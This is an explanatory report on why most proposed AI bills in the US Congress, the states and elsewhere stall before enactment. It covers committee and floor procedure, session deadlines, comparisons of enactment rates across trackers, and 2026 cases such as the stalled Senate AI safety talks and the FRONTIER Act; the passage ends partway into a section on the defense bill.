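# Why most proposed AI bills stall before enactment

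## How a bill becomes law and where it can stop

An AI bill is a proposed law whose main subject is the development, sale or use of artificial intelligence. Some AI bills would make developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. Others deal with chatbots that children use, or with software that ranks job applicants. Since 2023 legislators in the US Congress, the US states and a good many other countries have introduced thousands of AI bills and have turned a small share of them into law. (The organizations that count AI bills disagree about what belongs in the count, so their totals differ.)

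Most of the others stalled, meaning that they stopped moving without ever losing a vote and lapsed when the session ended. Most bills on other subjects end this way too. According to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, a guide from a US government relations firm, the vast majority of state bills are neither enacted nor rejected and "gradually peter out." Part of the reason is procedural. A bill can stop at many points in a legislature, and at most of them nobody has to vote against it.

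### From introduction to signature

Imagine a bill that would make AI companies report serious failures to a federal agency. Only a member of Congress can introduce it; say a member of the House does. The Speaker refers it to each committee whose subjects it touches, and each committee may work only on its own part. (The Senate nearly always picks a single committee, the one that handles the bill's main subject.)

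The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and that the chair decides which ones get any attention. The chair may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, but a bill can advance without one. The markup is the more important step, because committee members then amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. If the chair never schedules a markup, the bill normally stays in committee, even if nobody has publicly opposed it.

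A bill that gets through markup goes onto a calendar, a list of bills eligible for the floor, many of which never come up. In the House, leaders of the majority party choose which bills do. They bring up most of them under "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting to pass the bill. For the rest, they usually turn to the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats. The committee writes the terms of debate, and a simple majority of the House can then pass the bill.

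Bills are harder to pass in the Senate. The quick route is unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. Otherwise, opponents can filibuster by prolonging debate or threatening to, because no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Forcing an end to debate ("cloture") requires a motion signed by 16 senators, a wait of two session days and the votes of three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. A bill with 55 firm supporters can therefore stop in the Senate without a vote on its merits.

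If the reporting bill passes the House, a Senate committee and then the full Senate consider it in turn, and both chambers must pass identical text. More often than not, the second chamber accepts the first one's version unchanged. Otherwise, the two chambers send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group of members from both chambers, to negotiate a compromise that each chamber must accept or reject as a whole.

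The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so Congress tends to deal with the president's objections before passing a bill. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law without a signature, unless Congress has adjourned for good. In that case the bill dies, which is called a "pocket veto". States follow roughly the same process, with the governor in the president's role. By MultiState's count, eleven states give the governor a pocket veto.

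In practice, bills skip and repeat steps. A committee can write its own bill, and leaders sometimes bring a bill to the floor that no committee has reported. Even so, most bills in Congress and in many states never reach the floor. Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State*, collected about a million state bills and checked which ones passed their first chamber or at least got a recorded floor vote there. The share averaged 41% across states and ranged from under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts to 75% in Colorado and Arkansas. In their congressional data, 23,000 of 172,000 bills got that far, or about 13%. These figures cover every subject and predate the wave of AI bills, but the procedure has not changed much since.

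### When the session ends

A Congress lasts two years and meets in two annual sessions. Bills carry over from the first session to the second, but those still pending at the final adjournment of the second session die, even if they were never voted down (Congressional Research Service, *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress*, 2016). A sponsor who wants to continue has to introduce a new bill in the next Congress and start again in committee.

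The current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on January 3, 2027. On October 8, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a bill that would order the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Its sponsors then had less than three months, interrupted by an election, to complete every step above. The bill also competed with many others. House bill numbers had passed 10,950 by early November, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, while the National Archives' *Public Laws* listed 155 laws from this Congress as of December 3.

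State calendars are often much tighter. New Mexico's regular session in 2026 lasted 30 days, and Texas had no regular session that year because its legislature meets only in odd-numbered years. Some states allow carryover, which keeps an unfinished bill alive into the second year of a two-year session. MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates* lists 23 states that allow it and 27 that make sponsors start over. In its 2026 guide, the firm wrote that "more than half" of states have carryover. The difference may come from states that allow it only in limited cases, such as Maine, where the presiding officers must authorize a committee to hold a specific bill over, according to the Maine Legislature. In California, the state constitution requires a bill from the first year to pass its first chamber by January 31 of the second (Micheli, 2022, *The Return of Carryover Bills*).

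Carryover probably helps less than it seems to. In Hawaii every unpassed bill carries over, but Fukumoto (2023) says in *Bills that die one year rarely pass the next* that only a handful finally pass. This is a columnist's observation, not a count, but it is plausible because a chair who ignored a bill in the first year is often still chair in the second.

Many states also set a crossover deadline within the session, the date by which a bill must pass its first chamber. A bill that misses it usually fails, but legislators have workarounds. In Iowa, they can send a late bill to the appropriations or tax committees, which are exempt from the deadlines. Washington exempts bills that it certifies as necessary to implement the budget, and Illinois can revive any stalled bill in its autumn veto session.

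### Drafts, companions and must-pass bills

Press coverage of AI legislation uses the word "bill" for several different things. A discussion draft is a text that a member or committee circulates for comment before introducing a bill. It has no bill number, and no chamber can pass it in that form. A committee's working draft looks similar. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) carries the placeholder number "S. 0000" and a notice that it is for the committee and its staff, "in preparation for markup".

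A companion bill is an identical or very similar bill in the other chamber. Sponsors file companions so that both chambers can start work at the same time. Only one of the two can go to the president, though, so a tracker that counts both will record the other as a failure even when the policy becomes law.

Members also introduce some bills, known in Congress as "messaging bills," mainly to state a position, with little expectation that they will pass. Introducing the bill may be all the sponsor wanted. No official label marks these bills, so nobody can say exactly how many of the stalled AI bills are messaging bills, but the stalled bills should not all be counted as failed attempts to make law.

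Legislators also try to attach measures to must-pass bills, such as a budget or the annual US defense authorization. The defense bill that the House passed for fiscal 2026, for example, contained the text of a bill on survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Advocates of AI rules want to use the same method. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks for limits on military AI in the fiscal 2027 defense bill. By mid-October 2026, that bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

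State sponsors have less room for this because most state constitutions limit a bill to a single subject. *The Single Subject Rule* points out that courts have never settled what a subject is, so it is hard to say how much the limit constrains sponsors. The article quotes Michigan's supreme court as saying that almost any statute could be split into several bills.

### Six steps at 70%

After introduction, a bill must clear six steps: committee and floor in the first chamber, committee and floor in the second, agreement between the chambers on one text, and signature. If each step let through 70% of the bills that reached it, only about 12% would become law (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118), although no single step looks especially harsh. Removing one step would raise the share only to 17%. With all six steps and a 90% pass rate at each, it would be 53%.

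So the enactment rate (the share of introduced bills that become law in a stated period) can be low even if no particular person or group is blocking bills. But the calculation wrongly assumes that a bill's chance at each step is unrelated to how it fared at the others. Scholars debated a similar model decades ago, which multiplied the chances of approval at each stage of carrying out a federal program and made success look almost impossible. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the result depended on the model's assumptions and that the step probabilities had no empirical basis. The result here also depends on its assumptions, and the 70% is an invented number.

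The steps are linked partly because bills differ in strength. Suppose half of all bills are strong and pass each step 95% of the time, while the other half are weak and pass 45% of the time. Overall, 70% of bills would still pass the first step. But 37% of all bills would become law, three times the earlier figure, because the weak ones drop out early and most of the survivors are strong. By the sixth step, the pass rate would be about 94%.

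Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. Similarly, bills that leaders schedule for the floor typically have the votes to pass, according to the bill-tracking site GovTrack, which UCF's *Bills and Resolutions in Congress* reproduces. Very few bills therefore get through an early stage in Congress, but those that do are much more likely to get through each later one.

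This makes it hard to tell from the record why a bill stalled. A chair may leave a bill alone because the Senate would filibuster it or because the governor has promised a veto. The record will show that the bill stopped in committee, even though the obstacle was the expected filibuster or veto.

Reintroducing a bill also changes its odds. If a bill with a 12% chance of enactment per session were introduced in five successive sessions, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 47%. Attempts are not independent when the opponents stay the same, so the true figure is presumably lower for most bills, though an election or a scandal can raise it.

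### Outside the United States

In the European Union, a proposal normally has to come from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member governments sit, each amend it and must then agree on one text, which they usually negotiate in closed meetings with the Commission. No president can veto the result, but the Commission can withdraw its proposal until the Council acts on it. Unlike bills in the US Congress, pending proposals do not automatically lapse after an election, so a proposal can sit for years until somebody revives or withdraws it.

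In parliamentary systems such as Britain's and Canada's, the government usually has a majority in the lower house and controls most of its timetable. A bill that ministers want will generally pass if they give it time, but a bill from an individual member usually gets very little. The government also chooses, within limits, when to close a session, and unfinished bills die then unless members have agreed to carry them over or later vote to restore them. An early election also kills unfinished bills, including government bills with majority support.

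### What "failed" can mean

News reports and trackers often label a bill "failed", which can refer to at least five different outcomes. A sixth outcome looks like success.

| Fate | What happened | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled | Members stopped acting on the bill and it lapsed | Often nothing after the referral to committee |
| Voted down | Too few members supported it in committee or on the floor | A losing vote |
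| Vetoed | The legislature passed it and the president or governor refused it | A veto, often with written reasons |
| Withdrawn | The sponsor, or in the EU the Commission, took it back | A notice of withdrawal |
| Absorbed | Legislators put its text into another bill, which became law | The same as for a stalled bill |
| Enacted without its main duties | Legislators removed or weakened the central obligations, then passed it | A new law |

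Absorption is very common in Congress but easy to miss, because a tracker that follows bill numbers will list an absorbed bill as dead. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) used software that detects copied text to find bills that became law inside other bills, which they call hitchhikers. *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, their summary for a general audience on LegBranch, reports that hitchhikers are about half of all bills that become law. This count is conservative, since it covers only whole bills that passed within the same Congress. The 2010 US health care law is an extreme example of absorption. The bill that carried it began as seven pages on mortgage help for military personnel and ended at 900 pages. The researchers compared it section by section with bills that had not become law and found hundreds of matches.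 Republicans had first proposed some of the matching provisions, although no Republican voted for the law.

The sixth case distorts the count in the other direction. Sponsors know that a bill's chances depend on who would bear its costs, so they adjust it. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, built a theory of policy choice on that fact and examined ten pieces of environmental legislation to see how coupling a measure to other legislation, or phasing it in slowly, spread the costs and benefits. Sponsors of an AI bill can go further and remove its main obligation. A bill that first required outside audits might end up only creating a commission to study them. Only comparing the introduced text with the signed text will reveal this, and careful readers could still disagree about whether the original bill passed if, for example, developers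 must publish a safety plan but no longer have to let outsiders test their models.

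## How many AI bills become law, compared with other bills

About 10% to 18% of AI bills in US state legislatures become law, depending on the year and who does the counting. In Congress, around 2.5% do. Rates for bills in general are also low, and the available data do not show that AI bills fail more often than other bills in the same legislatures.

### Counts from the states

According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, state legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023. In 2024 they introduced 635 and enacted 99, or 16%. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 145, or 12%. From 2024 to 2025, the number of bills nearly doubled, while the number of laws rose by less than half. (MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 634 bills for 2024 and 144 laws for 2025, which does not change the rounded percentages.) By March 2026, legislators in 45 states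 had introduced 1,561 more bills, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026*.

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps its own database. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites it for more than 1,000 bills in 2025, though an NCSL employee told an Arizona committee "over 1,200", according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*. The Free State Foundation paper also cites the database for more than 800 bills by March 20, 2026. MultiState listed nearly twice as many that month. Its very broad definition probably explains much of the gap, though NCSL may also have been slower to add new bills.

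NCSL counted 1,539 AI bills and 280 laws for all of 2026, or 18%, according to *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), a blog post of November 25. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (Engine, 2026), from an advocacy group for startups, also puts the year's bills at more than 1,500. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announces a survey released on December 1 by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. It reports that nearly every state in session had introduced AI legislation, but gives no totals.

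*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports 159 AI laws for 2025. By July 1, 2026, there were 109 new laws from fewer states, compared with 121 at the same point in 2025. The center counts laws on data centers separately, with 28 by July 2026 and 37 for all of 2025.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with NCSL's 280. The center's count grew by 38 in the second half of 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would bring it to about 147. Adding the data center laws would still leave the total well below 280. The NCSL employee in Arizona spoke of measures that states "adopted or enacted", so the 280 may include resolutions, which legislatures adopt without making law. If so, the enactment rate is below 18%.

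The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, uses a much narrower definition. Its report *The State of State AI* (2025) covers 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Twenty of them, just under 10%, had become law or at least passed the legislature. Some of the twenty were still waiting for the governor of California or New York to act.

### Counts from Congress

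Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, scanned the federal government's bill records for the six Congresses since January 2015. Of the 82,967 bills they found, 558 had titles that matched AI terms, and 14 of those (2.5%) became law.

In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), members introduced nearly 20,000 bills and resolutions, and fewer than 300, or about 1.5%, became law. The total appears to include resolutions that cannot become law, so the rate for bills alone was slightly higher. AI bills appear to do a little better than average. Over more than a decade, 14 of 558 became law, about six more than a 1.5% rate would produce. With numbers this small, the 14 laws are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 4%.

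The 2.5% is also rough for other reasons. Le and colleagues ran the scan to check the legal status of bills for a dataset that tests whether language models can forecast policy, not to study enactment rates. The last Congress they covered, the 119th, had not finished, so some of the 558 bills were still pending. A title search also misses laws that deal with AI under another name. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a request. Its full title mentions deepfakes but not artificial intelligence, so whether it is among the 14 depends on the search terms.

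The scan also tracked bills by number, so it would have missed any that became law as part of other bills. This lowers the rate for all bills too, so it may not change the comparison much.

### A close-up: labels for AI-generated content

A count of bills on a single subject is easier to check, because somebody can read every bill. In *AI Watermarking* (2026), Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues counted proposals about labelling or detecting AI-generated content. They searched three trackers of US bills and the official repositories of the European Parliament and Council for terms such as "watermark", "provenance" and "deepfakes", covering January 2022 to early January 2025. Two researchers then read the results and discarded one document, which mentioned watermarking in connection with an environmental concern.

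The final sample contained 43 legislative documents, of which seven were enacted laws and 36 were bills classed as "rejected". The enactment rate was therefore 16%, the same as MultiState's figure for all AI bills in 2024. "Rejected" seems to mean only that a bill had not become law. Most of the 36 presumably stalled, but some may still have been pending. New Jersey's session, for example, ran through 2024 and 2025, so a New Jersey bill from 2024 could have passed after the search ended.

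The 16% is based on too few bills to be a precise estimate for labelling bills in general. Two more laws would have raised it to 21%, and two fewer would have lowered it to 12%. The rate was similar for a larger group, bills on companion chatbots. According to Brennen, state legislators had introduced more than 100 of these in 2026 by July and enacted 14.

| Source | What it covers | Bills | Laws | Share |
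|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, 2024 | State bills, very broad definition | 635 | 99 | 16% |
| MultiState, 2025 | The same | 1,208 | 145 | 12% |
| NCSL, 2026, from Niparko | State bills, possibly with resolutions | 1,539 | 280 | 18% |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | State bills that could affect private companies | 210 | 20 | 10% |
| Le and colleagues, since 2015 | Federal bills with AI terms in the title | 558 | 14 | 2.5% |
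| Fábrega and colleagues, 2022 to early 2025 | Bills on labelling AI content, mostly US | 43 | 7 | 16% |

### Problems with the denominator

Most of the trouble with these rates lies in the denominator, the number of bills introduced. Companion bills are the simplest example. In MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the firm says that it merged New York's companion bills in its list of laws but left them separate in its list of introduced bills. A New York policy that passed therefore counts as two bills but one law. If a tenth of the 1,208 bills in 2025 were second copies (an invented share), removing them would lift the rate from 12% to 13%. (The same page gives 136 laws out of 1,136 bills as 10%. The correct figure is 12%.)

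The timing of a count also affects the rate. When MultiState published that analysis in November 2025, seven states were still in session and New York's governor had not yet decided on a prominent AI safety bill. Even a count at the end of December is too early for bills from 2025 that carried over into 2026. If such a bill passes in the second year, it looks like a failure in the first year's figures, and it may then be counted among the second year's laws but not among that year's new bills. This might partly explain why the rates for 2024 and 2026, when most states were in the second year of a session, are higher than the rate for 2025, but that is only a guess because the figures cover just three years and come from two different trackers.

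Trackers also differ in which bills they count. MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition, task forces that study AI, and budget items that encourage AI investment. The Future of Privacy Forum leaves out changes to criminal law and bills on elections, which removes many of the deepfake bills. This choice has a large effect on the number of laws, since 67 of the 144 AI laws that MultiState counted for 2025 deal with deepfakes. The effect on the enactment rate is harder to determine because MultiState's summary of the year doesn't give the number of deepfake bills.

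The enactment rate also depends on whether bills on the government's own use of AI are counted. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* sorted the year's state AI bills by theme and found 223 on public-sector governance, more than on any other theme. Leaving them out would shrink a list of roughly a thousand bills by about a fifth. The Future of Privacy Forum treats such bills inconsistently. Its twenty successful bills exclude measures that deal only with government use, but government-use bills make up 14.6% of the 210 in its breakdown by category. If none of those 31 or so bills is among the twenty, the rate for the remaining bills would be 11%.

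The number of AI bills in Colorado varies almost threefold depending on the definition. CAID (2026), which tracks the state's legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills, but only 38 have AI as their primary subject. Thirteen of those 38 became law, a rate of 34%. Dividing the 13 laws by all 108 bills would understate that rate as 12%.

State bill counts can also miss proposals that become law as part of another bill. In 2025, New York enacted safety rules for companion chatbots and a disclosure rule for personalized algorithmic pricing in one bill, S 3008, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Any separate bill that proposed one of those rules would count as a failure.

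Collections of notable policies are the least suitable source for a passage rate, because failed bills attract little attention and so tend to be left out. Besides scanning federal bills, Le and colleagues collected AI policies from many countries and audited 1,233 of them, including regulations and national strategies as well as bills. They recorded 428 as in force, 792 as pending and 13 as dead. Of the policies with a settled outcome, 97% were in force, but this doesn't show that AI policies nearly always pass.

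### State AI bills against all state bills

Judging whether AI bills do unusually badly requires the enactment rate for other bills. The *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026) gives that rate for every state and the District of Columbia as of August 17, 2026. Van Erven works for FiscalNote, which sells legislative data, and the report advertises the company's products. But it prints the number of bills and laws for each state, so readers can recalculate the rates.

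Enactment rates vary widely between states. Colorado enacted 69.7% of its bills, New York 8.9%, New Jersey 2.9% and Minnesota 1.1%. The median was 19.5%. Comparing MultiState's 12% for AI bills with that median would exaggerate the gap, because the median gives Wyoming, with 260 bills, the same weight as New York, with 16,078. Adding up van Erven's figures for all 51 jurisdictions gives 19,832 laws from 122,588 bills, or 16%. MultiState similarly reports that less than 15% of state bills become law on average.

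A closer comparison uses bills introduced in 2025. Van Erven followed these bills in the 30 jurisdictions with two-year or biennial sessions until August 2026, when 14% had become law. MultiState's 12% covers AI bills from the same year but only counts those enacted by the end of December, so AI bills in states that allow carryover had several months less to pass. That alone could account for the gap of two percentage points.

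Van Erven groups New Jersey with the states where a bill must pass in 2026 or die, but MultiState lists it as beginning a new two-year session in 2026. If MultiState is right, New Jersey's 2.9% rate was measured less than eight months into a two-year session. Van Erven also notes that the state was still in session and that its rate could rise.

### What rate should one expect?

Because states differ this much, a national rate for AI bills depends heavily on where legislators introduce them. Jurisdiction also mattered when Le and colleagues tried to predict which of 99 AI bills from several jurisdictions had passed (38 had). A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal one scored 86%, where 50% is chance. A language model given the text of the bill scored 80%.

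The way to adjust for this is to calculate the rate that AI bills would have if each one did exactly as well as the average bill in its own state. Multiply the number of AI bills in each state by that state's overall enactment rate, add up the results, and divide by the total number of AI bills:

expected rate = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … )

Here n₁ is the number of AI bills in the first state and r₁ is the share of all bills that became law there. Suppose that legislators introduced 100 AI bills, with 60 in New York, 30 in New Jersey and 10 in Colorado. These bill counts are invented, but the rates are van Erven's. New York's 60 bills would produce 5.3 laws at 8.9%, New Jersey's 30 would produce 0.9 at 2.9%, and Colorado's 10 would produce 7.0 at 69.7%. The total is about 13 laws, so the expected rate is 13%.

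If 13 of the 100 bills became law, AI bills would be passing at the same rate as other bills. Comparing that 13% with the simple average of the three states' rates, 27%, would wrongly suggest that AI bills fail far more often. The expected rate is also sensitive to small changes in where bills are introduced. Colorado's ten bills account for more than half of the expected laws, and moving five of them to New York would cut the expected rate to 10%.

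A proper comparison requires the number of AI bills in every state, counted by one definition, and each state's overall enactment rate for the same session. None of the trackers above combines the two. Partial figures for Texas and Colorado suggest opposite conclusions.

In 2025, Texas considered 41 AI bills in the five most common topic areas and enacted more than a quarter of them, or at least 11, according to *More than 1000 AI bills later*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Texas enacted 16.6% of all bills that session, a rate that would have produced about seven laws from the 41 AI bills. The AI bills thus did better than Texas bills overall, although a difference of four laws could be luck.

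Colorado's AI bills seem to have become law less often than its other bills. CAID lists 38 Colorado bills with AI as their main subject, 13 of which became law. Nine of the 38 were introduced in 2026 and may still have been pending. If those nine are left out and all 13 laws came from earlier years, the AI bills passed at a rate of 45%. At the state's overall rate of 69.7%, the remaining 29 bills would have produced about 20 laws. This comparison is weaker than the one for Texas because it sets several years of AI bills against a single year of all bills. Colorado's AI bills still passed at more than three times the national rate for AI bills, which illustrates how much the state matters.

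Van Erven also compared bills by subject in the 15 states that enacted the most bills, using an AI model to assign each bill to one category. The share that became law ranged from 20% for trade to 36% for agriculture, with most categories in the twenties. "Digital" bills, which cover AI, privacy and online platforms, made up 2.1% of the new laws, and she concludes that comparatively few digital bills have become law so far.

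Her own range suggests instead that digital laws were rare mainly because legislators introduced fewer digital bills. The report gives no separate rate for digital bills, but if the range covers every category, at least a fifth of them passed. The 203 digital laws would then have come from about 1,000 bills at most, compared with 11,859 bills on social policy. This is only indirect evidence about AI, since a bill on AI in hiring would fall under employment and the sample leaves out California. The 20% rate is also not a fair standard for AI bills nationwide, because these 15 states were the ones with the most laws.

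Comparing AI bills with all bills is also difficult because the total includes appropriations, local measures and procedural bills, many of which a legislature has to pass or has little reason to oppose. In van Erven's 15 states, the category made up mostly of such bills accounts for 2,780 of the 9,843 laws, or 28%. Few AI bills are this routine, so even if they pass slightly less often than bills overall, they might pass as often as other contested proposals.

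The data rule out AI bills failing at several times the normal rate. They don't show whether AI bills do a few percentage points better or worse than other bills, or why any AI bill failed.

An overall passage rate also counts a law that sets up a study group the same as one that makes companies test their products. Of the 144 state AI laws in 2025, MultiState found that only 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Another 27 contained no mandates, 22 applied only to government, and most of the rest dealt with deepfakes. The closest available rate for bills that would bind companies is the Future of Privacy Forum's 10%, based on 210 bills. That is slightly below MultiState's 12% for all AI bills that year, but with so few bills the difference could easily be chance. Finding out whether such bills do worse than comparable ones on other subjects would require the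 same figure for bills that put new duties on, say, banks or drug companies.

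## Committees, crowded calendars and the end of the session

Most AI bills that stall do so because someone who controls the agenda never takes them up. In Congress, that person is usually a committee chair or a majority-party leader, either of whom can block a bill this way without a vote.

A committee chair can easily decline to take up a bill, because no rule sets a deadline for acting on it and the chair doesn't have to give reasons. Holding a markup, by contrast, requires staff to negotiate the text, may force colleagues to cast awkward votes, and leaves the committee less time for other bills. A chair who is lukewarm about a bill will therefore tend to leave it alone.

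Supporters of a stalled bill have few ways to advance it. In the House, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to bring a bill out of committee and to the floor, but members of the majority party seldom want to defy their leaders in public. In the Senate, a sponsor can ask for unanimous consent to pass the bill, but any senator can block the request by objecting.

Inaction on AI may be getting politically riskier. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Still, a voter angry that nothing passed would have trouble finding out which committee chair to blame, and only voters in that chair's state or district can vote the chair out.

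### Out of committee, but not onto the House floor

In the summer of 2026, the House Science Committee marked up ten AI bills and sent them all to the full House with a favorable report. *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, by the committee's Democrats, lists what happened to each of the 30 amendments that members offered. The committee adopted 19 by voice vote, in which nobody records how each member voted. Sponsors withdrew nine, and the other two, both to a bill about AI education, failed on recorded votes. The committee replaced the entire text of eight bills. Democrats wrote five of the replacements, although Republicans held the majority.

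Most bills stop in committee, but these had cleared it with hardly any visible opposition. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor, according to the trade news site Broadband Breakfast.

The August recess explains part of the delay. A shortage of floor time is only a limited explanation, because leaders can bring up bills like these under suspension of the rules, with 40 minutes of debate each, or a little over seven hours for all eleven. But the sponsors of many other reported bills can also argue that theirs would take little time, and leaders can't say yes to all of them. An unopposed bill can therefore wait a long time if no leader considers it urgent.

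By September 28, the Senate was entering its last week before the midterms. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the election, a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs AI imposes on consumers.

### Nineteen days in the Senate

The Senate's main attempt at an AI safety law in 2026 stalled before it became a bill. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By the next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, but still called it the best chance for action that year.

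Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said senators were discussing a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were meeting a duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (September 16, 2026) that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut".

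Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat working with him, both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill, so "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

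As chair, Cruz could have scheduled a markup of a text that only Republicans supported, but he treated agreement with Democrats as a precondition. That makes sense, because a Republican bill would probably have cleared the committee and then stalled on the floor, where Republicans held 53 seats and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. The prospect of that floor vote was part of the reason the talks broke down before the markup.

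It was also unclear then whether the senators would manage to introduce a bill before the election. If they never do, enactment rates will leave out their failed attempt, because trackers count only introduced bills.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a floor vote on their existing bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). On September 30, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to pass a bill on the Senate floor that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Cruz blocked it single-handedly, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico.

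A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. That same week, the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, and sent them to the House, as Belmore (2026) noted in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. So the Senate had time to pass a Democrat's bills, provided that nobody objected. An objection doesn't kill a bill, but the bill then needs a majority leader willing to spend days of floor time on cloture, and leaders do that for only a few bills.

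### One bill, two committees

Congress assigns bills to committees by subject, and an AI bill can fall under more than one committee. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went the same day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, in addition, to the Science Committee, "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker". The entry lists no later action.

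The first committee named in such a referral has primary responsibility. The Science Committee can keep its share of the bill until the Speaker sets a deadline, so normally either both chairs have to agree to act, or one has to act and the Speaker has to cut the other's time short. Sponsors sometimes avoid this by leaving out whatever would trigger a second referral, but a bill on frontier models would lose a good deal of its content that way.

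H.R. 9925 has support on the Science Committee, where two of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wrote replacement texts for bills at the summer markup. The primary committee, Energy and Commerce, was a harder problem. According to the Miami Herald, the proposal didn't have full support among Republicans, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, planned to look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Brett Guthrie, on AI. The sponsors would therefore have to persuade Guthrie in particular, and the backing of three Republican colleagues may not be enough.

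Several Senate Democrats want a new committee for AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona had also asked for one. The topics listed by the Office of Senator Gallego include national security, jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure and energy. Nearly all of these already belong to some standing committee.

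The idea became more important after Democrats won the Senate in November and began choosing a leader. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two contenders, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". His letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), suggests a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep pace with AI. Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

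Van Hollen responded with a different design that combined a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members with stronger oversight of the AI industry by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

The proposals don't specify the powers that would determine whether either body would get more bills passed. Hickenlooper writes that a select committee could "complement" the other committees, but doesn't say whether it could send bills to the floor. If it could, and the existing committees kept their jurisdiction over AI, sponsors would have to satisfy one more chair. If it could only hold hearings, senators might become better informed without bills moving any faster. Taking AI away from the existing committees would shorten a bill's path, but their chairs would have to give up power over one of the most prominent subjects in Congress.

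### Riding on the defense bill

The usual way around these obstacles is to attach a measure to the annual defense bill. This works even for popular proposals that have not had their own vote. A bill on survivor benefits for firefighters went into the fiscal 2026 defense bill, and its House version had 175 cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance.

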